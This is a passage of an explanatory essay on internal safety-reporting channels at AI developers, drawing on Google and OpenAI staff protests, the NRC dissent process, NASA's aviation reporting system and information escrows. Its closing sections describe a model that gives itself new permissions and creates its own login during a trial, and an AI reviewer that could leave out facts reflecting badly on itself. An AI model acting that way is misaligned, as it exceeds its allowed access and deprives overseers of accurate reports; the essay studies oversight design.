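A group of employees can also use its influence for purposes that other staff don't share. In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on AI issues such as facial recognition and fairness. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove her, mainly because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member withdrew, and some people objected to a third, who ran a drone company. Google cancelled the council nine days after announcing it, before its first meeting.

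One view is that politics displaced risk assessment here. The petitioners, only about 2% of the workforce, were not reporting that any Google system was dangerous. Yet they helped to end a body that might have found real problems, and Google lost the advice of the other members too. The episode could also have taught conservative employees to keep their opinions to themselves, and made them less willing to draw attention to themselves by reporting a danger they saw later.

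The opposing view is that nobody can assess these risks without making value judgements. A council that advises on fairness has to decide whose treatment matters and how much. If facial recognition often misclassifies transgender people, council members may consider the problem serious or minor depending on whether they think transgender people deserve protection. On this view, choosing the members was part of the risk assessment, and employees had good reason to care about it.

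Both views have some force, but the second would justify objecting to almost any member of any panel. A conservative employee could say just as sincerely that a council without James would overlook harms that matter to half the country. If each side can remove the people it distrusts, only members without known opinions will be left, and they may not be the best judges. The loss in this case was probably small, because the council could only advise and Google planned just four meetings that year. Losing a panel that could stop a release would be much worse.

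The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their employers to resist similar pressure. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to take over the work Anthropic had refused. It is hard to argue that managers had captured the signatories, because they were supporting a competitor's position against their own companies' commercial interests.

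Their objections combined testable claims about danger with moral claims. An engineer might say, for example, that a model mistakes civilians for soldiers one time in fifty. If she says instead that no company should help a government spy on its own citizens, she is making a moral claim, and she would object even more strongly if the system worked perfectly. Her expertise gives extra weight to her claim about errors but little to her moral claim.

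A reporting system can handle both technical and moral objections if it asks people to separate them. The form could ask what might happen, how likely it is, and why the company should refuse to accept it. An investigator could check the first two answers, while the third would go to the executives or directors who decide what business the company does. An engineer shouldn't have to present a moral objection as a technical one to get someone to read it. If she did, investigators would waste time on the wrong question, and managers might start to suspect that technical reports were political.

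Protests about values can also lead to rules about risk. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google then let the contract expire and published its AI Principles, in which it promised not to develop certain harmful technologies. Later employees could hold the company to those principles. A faction can therefore improve a company's rules, but it captures a risk channel if it uses the channel to pass off its own values as findings about danger.

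### Who is left after worried employees leave?

Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 7 September 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns*, reports that Coxon accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He asked other researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or call for different conditions.

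Two senior Anthropic employees publicly supported some of his claims and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. Both men were well known and hard to replace, so a junior engineer could not be sure of the same tolerance. But their posts are good evidence that people can criticise Anthropic quite harshly without leaving it.

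David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also quit by early October, calling the company's culture broken. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to. On 8 October the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

Leaving has advantages. A public resignation can reach people whom no internal channel reaches, and former employees often find it easier to criticise. In 2025, nine former OpenAI employees were among more than 30 people who asked two attorneys general to intervene in the company's restructuring (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). The threat to leave is also powerful, as OpenAI's staff showed in 2023. And someone who thinks the work itself is wrong may not want to keep doing it just to be able to report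 on it.

The people who leave over safety may be the ones most likely to report a danger. The economist Albert Hirschman described a similar problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, the members who care most about quality often leave first, and it loses its most active critics.

In the earlier example of a hazard with twenty witnesses, suppose the three specialists resign and the company replaces them with people as reluctant to report as the other 17. With an open channel, the chance of at least one report falls from 86% to 64%. If only specialists may report, it falls from 66% to 14%. Resignations therefore weaken an open channel much less than one restricted to specialists.

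Managers can have the same effect without firing anyone. Campbell's team at OpenAI studied how to prepare for highly capable AI. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024, and she testified that about half of its members left rather than take another job there. She left too, because she saw no other role that would let her do the work she wanted. OpenAI may have had ordinary reasons for reorganising, but it lost people whose job was to think about what might go wrong. In October 2026 it dismissed three safety researchers, which reduced their number further.

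Anthropic's stock market listing could lead more employees to leave, a possibility Palazzolo raises in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, though it is too early to know. If tired or unhappy employees leave once they can sell their stock, the company may lose experienced critics. Those who stay because much of their stock is still locked up may be rich enough to speak freely but have a strong reason not to damage the share price. A company could learn from departures by interviewing everyone who leaves and sending any safety concerns they mention straight to the board.

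### How many people would someone have to capture?

The three arrangements have different weak points.

| | Company-wide channel | Specialist panel | Anonymous forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Most employees own shares, but contractors usually don't | A few senior members may own a great deal | Wishful thinking can push every answer the same way |
| Management | Can ignore or bury reports | Often chooses the members | Chooses the questions and what to publish |
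| Faction | Can flood it with reports | Can win a majority or force it to close | Needs most forecasters to control the median |
| Departures | Other witnesses remain | A few can remove most of its expertise | Well-informed answers disappear, perhaps unnoticed |

A company-wide channel is hard to capture by influencing the people who report. Even if a thousand employees own shares, one of them may care more about the danger than about the money, and one good report is enough to flag the risk. Contractors have no stock to protect, which is a reason to include them apart from their expertise. But all the reports may go to the same reader, and a manager who controls that person can suppress every one of them.

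Three votes control a panel of five, so an executive who appoints the members needs to find only three people who will usually agree with him. Companies don't choose panels at random, but if they did, a faction with 10% of staff would have less than a 1% chance of filling at least three seats. Shares are also a bigger problem on a panel of senior specialists than among staff as a whole, because senior specialists tend to have joined early and so own the most. The problem is cheaper to fix on a panel, though, since paying five people in cash or appointing outsiders is much easier than taking equity away from thousands of employees.

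Controlling the median of 501 anonymous forecasts takes 251 people. No manager could safely approach that many, and a faction of that size would be a majority of the forecasters. Money is harder to guard against, because it can affect everyone at once without any conspiracy. Traders in Google's internal prediction markets became more optimistic after the company's share price rose, and taking the median doesn't remove a bias that most people share. Scoring forecasts for accuracy should reduce that bias over time, but probably not for rare catastrophes.

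A manager who wanted a reassuring forecast could get one by choosing the questions, without influencing the forecasters or manipulating a market. If nobody asks about the contractor pipeline, 501 honest and independent answers about other systems will not reveal that the pipeline's filter is off.

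## Can the three arrangements be combined?

A manager who controls the forecast questions can leave out the contractor pipeline. This is much harder if the company has to turn staff reports into forecast questions, because one engineer who finds an empty log can then get the pipeline onto the list. Specialists can also learn from staff reports about systems they never open. No AI developer appears to combine all three arrangements yet, but the US nuclear regulator and American aviation have long combined open reporting with expert review.

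### How nuclear staff challenge a decision

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American reactors. Its staff can formally object to a position that the agency has already adopted by filing a "differing professional opinion". The agency's handbook, *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023), sets out the steps:

1. Almost any employee or contractor can file, usually after discussing the matter with managers. The programme doesn't accept anonymous objections, but a manager can file for someone who wants to stay confidential.
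2. A panel, normally of three, reviews the objection. If the filer suggests names, one member comes from that list. The chair can't be the filer's boss, and the panel should, where possible, leave out anyone who helped to form the disputed position.
3. The panel agrees a short summary of the objection with the filer, investigates, and makes recommendations.
4. A senior manager, normally from the office that issued the disputed document, decides and gives written reasons. The panel's recommendations don't bind this manager.
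5. An employee can appeal to the agency's top manager, or in some cases to the commissioners. A contractor can't appeal.
6. When the case closes, the filer can ask the agency to publish the file. Managers decide what to release, and the agency keeps the file for 30 years.

This would suit the researcher who objects to weeks of unsupervised experiments, because he wouldn't need to show that anyone had broken a rule. The panel would also have to judge his argument, which OpenAI's reviewers don't have to do. The handbook tells panels to ignore a filer's qualifications and possible motives.

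The process has been slow. In 2023 the agency aimed to decide a case in 135 working days and an appeal in 77, or about ten months for both. It sometimes missed these targets. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the target for a first decision is now 11 to 21 working days. The agency ranks each objection by its importance to safety, checks whether it has already answered the same one, and frees the reviewers from other work. In two trial cases under a related process for objections to drafts, the agency took an average of 7.5 days.

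Staff use the two processes at most about ten times a year, so the right to a panel and an appeal has not overwhelmed the agency. But fear may partly explain the low number. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey of people who had filed formal objections. Three-quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, and 63% felt excluded from work activities. Only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. The agency's inspector general confirmed several of the complaints about reviews.

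With so few filings a year, these percentages probably describe a small number of people. A later survey has the same problem. Every respondent in 2016 reported a negative consequence of filing, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* acknowledges that this result could come from a single worker, though its author had heard privately from more than one.

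In 2025 the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that wants faster reactor licensing, brought together former NRC officials, and they still wanted to keep the process. *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) reports complaints that cases could drag on for years and that minor issues took too much time. But one former branch chief thought many significant concerns might have gone unaddressed without the process. Some filers didn't expect to change the decision and only wanted the agency to record their view.

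Written records also let outsiders check how managers treat objections. In September 2026, while the NRC was revising 27 sets of rules at the president's direction, two senior Democrats in Congress asked it for every objection that staff had filed about the changes, with management's replies. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published their letter. The board of an AI developer could ask for the same kind of record before approving a new safety framework.

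### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountaintop in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so it asked NASA, which can do neither, to collect the reports. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846, about half of them from airline pilots, and sent out 36 alerts.

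NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the Aviation Safety Reporting System handles each report. Two analysts read it within five working days, and one may phone the reporter with questions. They then remove everything that could identify the reporter, send back the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and destroy the original. The report is therefore confidential while the analysts still have questions, and close to anonymous afterwards.

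Reporters also get limited immunity. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or a suspension if the pilot:

- broke the rule by accident;
- wasn't involved in a crime or an accident, and didn't show a lack of competence;
- has had no violation found against them in the previous five years;
- sent NASA a report within ten days.

NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard. It can only alert somebody who can. After one alert in 2023, the Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X so that pilots wouldn't mistake some pavement for part of the active airfield, but another airport could ignore such an alert. Reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports can't show how common a hazard is. The system also depends on government money. Some people worried about cuts in 2025, although Wiles, in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, quotes an assurance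 that the government was conducting a routine review.

AI developers could copy the immunity fairly easily. An engineer who switched off a filter for a test and forgot to switch it back on has a strong reason to say nothing. So does a contractor who would have to admit asking the model about pathogens. A company could promise not to discipline either of them for an honest mistake they report within ten days.

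A neutral body that collects reports from every developer would also help, because a fault at one company may exist at others. The Next Web reports that Anthropic disclosed its missing filter partly so that other developers would check for the same gap. Removing names would protect reporters less well than it does in aviation, though, because perhaps only three people can open a particular log, while thousands of pilots may use the same runway.

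### Sealed reports that wait for a second witness

Some employees would report a problem if they knew they weren't the only one reporting it. Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed a solution in *Information Escrows* (2012), using sexual harassment as a main example. An employee leaves a report with a trusted third party, who keeps it sealed until a set number of other people have reported the same problem, then releases all the reports together. This lowers *C* in the earlier calculation, the employee's expected loss from speaking, and probably raises *p*, the chance that speaking leads to a fix.

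Suppose each person who sees a problem has a 10% chance of reporting it openly but a 40% chance of leaving a sealed report, and that the third party releases the reports once it has two. The last column of the table adds a rule. If nobody else has reported the problem after two weeks, the third party asks the lone reporter whether to release the report anyway, and half of such reporters agree.

| People who see the problem | Open reports only | Sealed until two match | Sealed, with a choice after two weeks |
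|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 19% | 16% | 40% |
| 3 | 27% | 35% | 57% |
| 5 | 41% | 66% | 79% |

In an invented example, witnesses decide independently and sealing makes each of them four times as likely to report. With five witnesses, the escrow raises the chance that the company hears of the problem from 41% to 66%, but with only one witness it cuts the chance to zero. If sealing increased people's willingness to report by less, the escrow could be worse than an open channel even with several witnesses.

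A lone warning can also arrive late. If the storage engineer leaves a sealed report about the empty log on 1 March and a contractor reports the same gap on 20 April, the filter stays off for seven more weeks, although a tester could have checked it in an hour. Even the two-week rule would be too slow for such a fault, so the third party should urge anyone who knows of an urgent technical fault to report it openly.

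Matching the reports is also difficult. Two people who accuse the same manager will both name the manager. But the engineer would describe an empty log and the contractor an answer about pathogens, so somebody would have to read both reports to realise that they concern the same filter. An escrow therefore works better for a complaint about a manager who tells testers to skip checks than for most technical problems. It also gives little protection against a faction, since two friends can agree to file matching reports.

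### What Anthropic already combines

Anthropic partly combines an open channel with a specialist panel. Staff comments on each Risk Report go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and at least 200 employees receive the final report without redactions.

Unlike the public, these readers can compare the full report with the published one. Anthropic must get an outside review if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version omits too much for a reader to judge its conclusions. The CEO, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can each declare that a report omits too much, so a worried employee has to convince only one of them. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, so this rule will probably apply to its next report if the redactions are heavy.

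The 200 readers are less than 4% of Anthropic's staff, and the policy doesn't specify who chooses them. With so many readers, each may also assume someone else has checked the difficult parts. Anthropic could pick some readers at random and make each one responsible for a particular section.

Outside evaluators can also warn of risks, and they don't depend on the company for promotion. Under Anthropic's rules, reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, and they may publish criticism of how it treated them. But they receive the report up to a week after the board does and then have 30 days to comment, so Anthropic may have acted on the report's conclusions before they respond. The company says it wants to move towards having outside reviews finished before the board completes its own.

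Evaluators also see only what the company and its employees show them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who say their contact with outsiders was part of the reason. Other employees may therefore tell evaluators as little as possible. A written rule on what staff may share would protect both the company's secrets and the employees who answer evaluators' questions.

### An AI model as a reviewer

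Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos 5, provided another source of warnings when it reviewed the August 2026 Risk Report. The review pointed out that a mechanism for excluding certain data had failed repeatedly, and that some tests had leaked into training data, which makes good results on those tests much weaker evidence. It also argued that Anthropic could have described the fully redacted incident in general terms, and disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the risk rating.

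Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said some would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but it published the report anyway. Even a review that takes only 24 minutes is of limited use if the authors don't leave a few days to address its findings.

A model with bad goals would have a reason to hide evidence of them, a conflict of interest that the review acknowledges at the start. The review's criticisms are somewhat reassuring, but a model could raise three real problems and leave out a fourth. Anthropic could measure this by secretly removing ten important facts from a draft, including some that reflect badly on Claude, and counting how many of the omissions the model reports. A model from another developer would have less of a conflict, but Anthropic would have to share its secrets with a competitor's system.

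A model that can search a company's messages might be able to work out who wrote an anonymous report. Anthropic already plans to use AI to look through its development logs for worrying behaviour by people as well as by models. It should give these tools no access to the reporting channel and forbid anyone to use them to find out who wrote a report.

### Advice before a report, and an audit afterwards

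An employee may first want to know whether her worry makes sense. Through AIWI, insiders can confidentially ask independent experts a question, without naming themselves or revealing company secrets, and then decide whether to report. But an expert who knows nothing about the system can give only a general answer. The storage engineer might learn that a missing log is worth checking, but not whether her company's filter is off.

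People who get outside advice may still raise their warnings inside the company. AIWI cites US Securities and Exchange Commission figures showing that three-quarters of the people who received the Commission's whistleblower awards had first tried to deal with the problem inside their organisations.

Internal auditors could help after someone files a report. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Jonas Schuett proposes an audit team that is independent of senior managers and answers directly to the board. Safety specialists would still assess the models, while the auditors would check whether the company's methods for managing risk work. For example, they could reopen 20 rejected reports a year, or file a realistic test report and track how it is handled. The team would need people who understand AI well. Otherwise, it might check only that the paperwork was complete.

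### One concern, from report to board

Suppose the researcher's company combines all three arrangements. He reports that a model left alone for weeks might give itself new permissions without anyone noticing. He puts the chance at 20% and asks for a person to review the model's work every day. An outside firm keeps his name on file and passes messages to him under a code name. The first person to read the report can't settle the matter with a quick test, so she sends it to a panel.

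The panel has three members. One comes from a list he suggested, and none of them approved the project or works for its head. They have ten working days, and the long experiments can't start until they finish. If they miss the deadline, the case goes straight to the board, so nobody can defeat the objection by delaying it.

Meanwhile, the company asks 80 employees who run or monitor AI agents to forecast how likely reviewers are to find an unapproved permission within the first 14 days if the experiments go ahead as planned. The median answer is 10%, but nine people answer above 50%. The panel invites all 80 to give reasons, so that it doesn't question only the worried ones. Two report that a model created its own login during an earlier, smaller trial, which no one on the panel had heard about.

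Two members now recommend daily review, while the third thinks automatic monitoring is enough. The executive in charge rejects daily review because it would slow the work by a third, and must give that reason in writing. The researcher disputes the rejection, which sends the case to three directors who aren't company executives. They read the researcher's original report, both opinions from the panel, all 80 forecasts and the executive's reasons. An internal auditor checks that the file is complete, and an outside evaluator answers the directors' technical questions.

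Five working days later, the directors approve the experiments, with daily review for the first two weeks. They could also have sided with the executive. The researcher can't appeal again unless he has new information, a limit the NRC also uses. The process has taken a little over three weeks.

| Step | Main cost | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can report | A reader's time | The details may identify the reporter if few people know about the project |
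| Specialists assess by a deadline | 30 days of expert work, if all three do nothing else | They may share a blind spot or rush a difficult case |
| Staff forecast an event | About four hours for 80 answers, plus the time to write and settle the question | More people learn about a secret project, and the answers can't settle how much risk is acceptable |
| An executive replies in writing | A few hours, and a document that could later appear in court | The reasons may be vague |
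| The board hears a disputed rejection | A week's delay and the directors' time | Directors may lack expertise or own shares |

Ten such cases a year would take about 300 days of specialist work, or a little more than one full-time job. A large developer could afford that, though its experts may not have ten free days just before a launch. The company would also have to give different people control of different steps. If one executive appointed the reader, chose the panel, wrote the forecast question and briefed the directors, that executive could still suppress the researcher's objection.

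Three weeks is too long for some dangers, so the storage engineer's report should go to a tester rather than a panel. If the filter is off, the tester needs the authority to have it switched on or the pipeline closed that same day. The company can investigate the cause afterwards.
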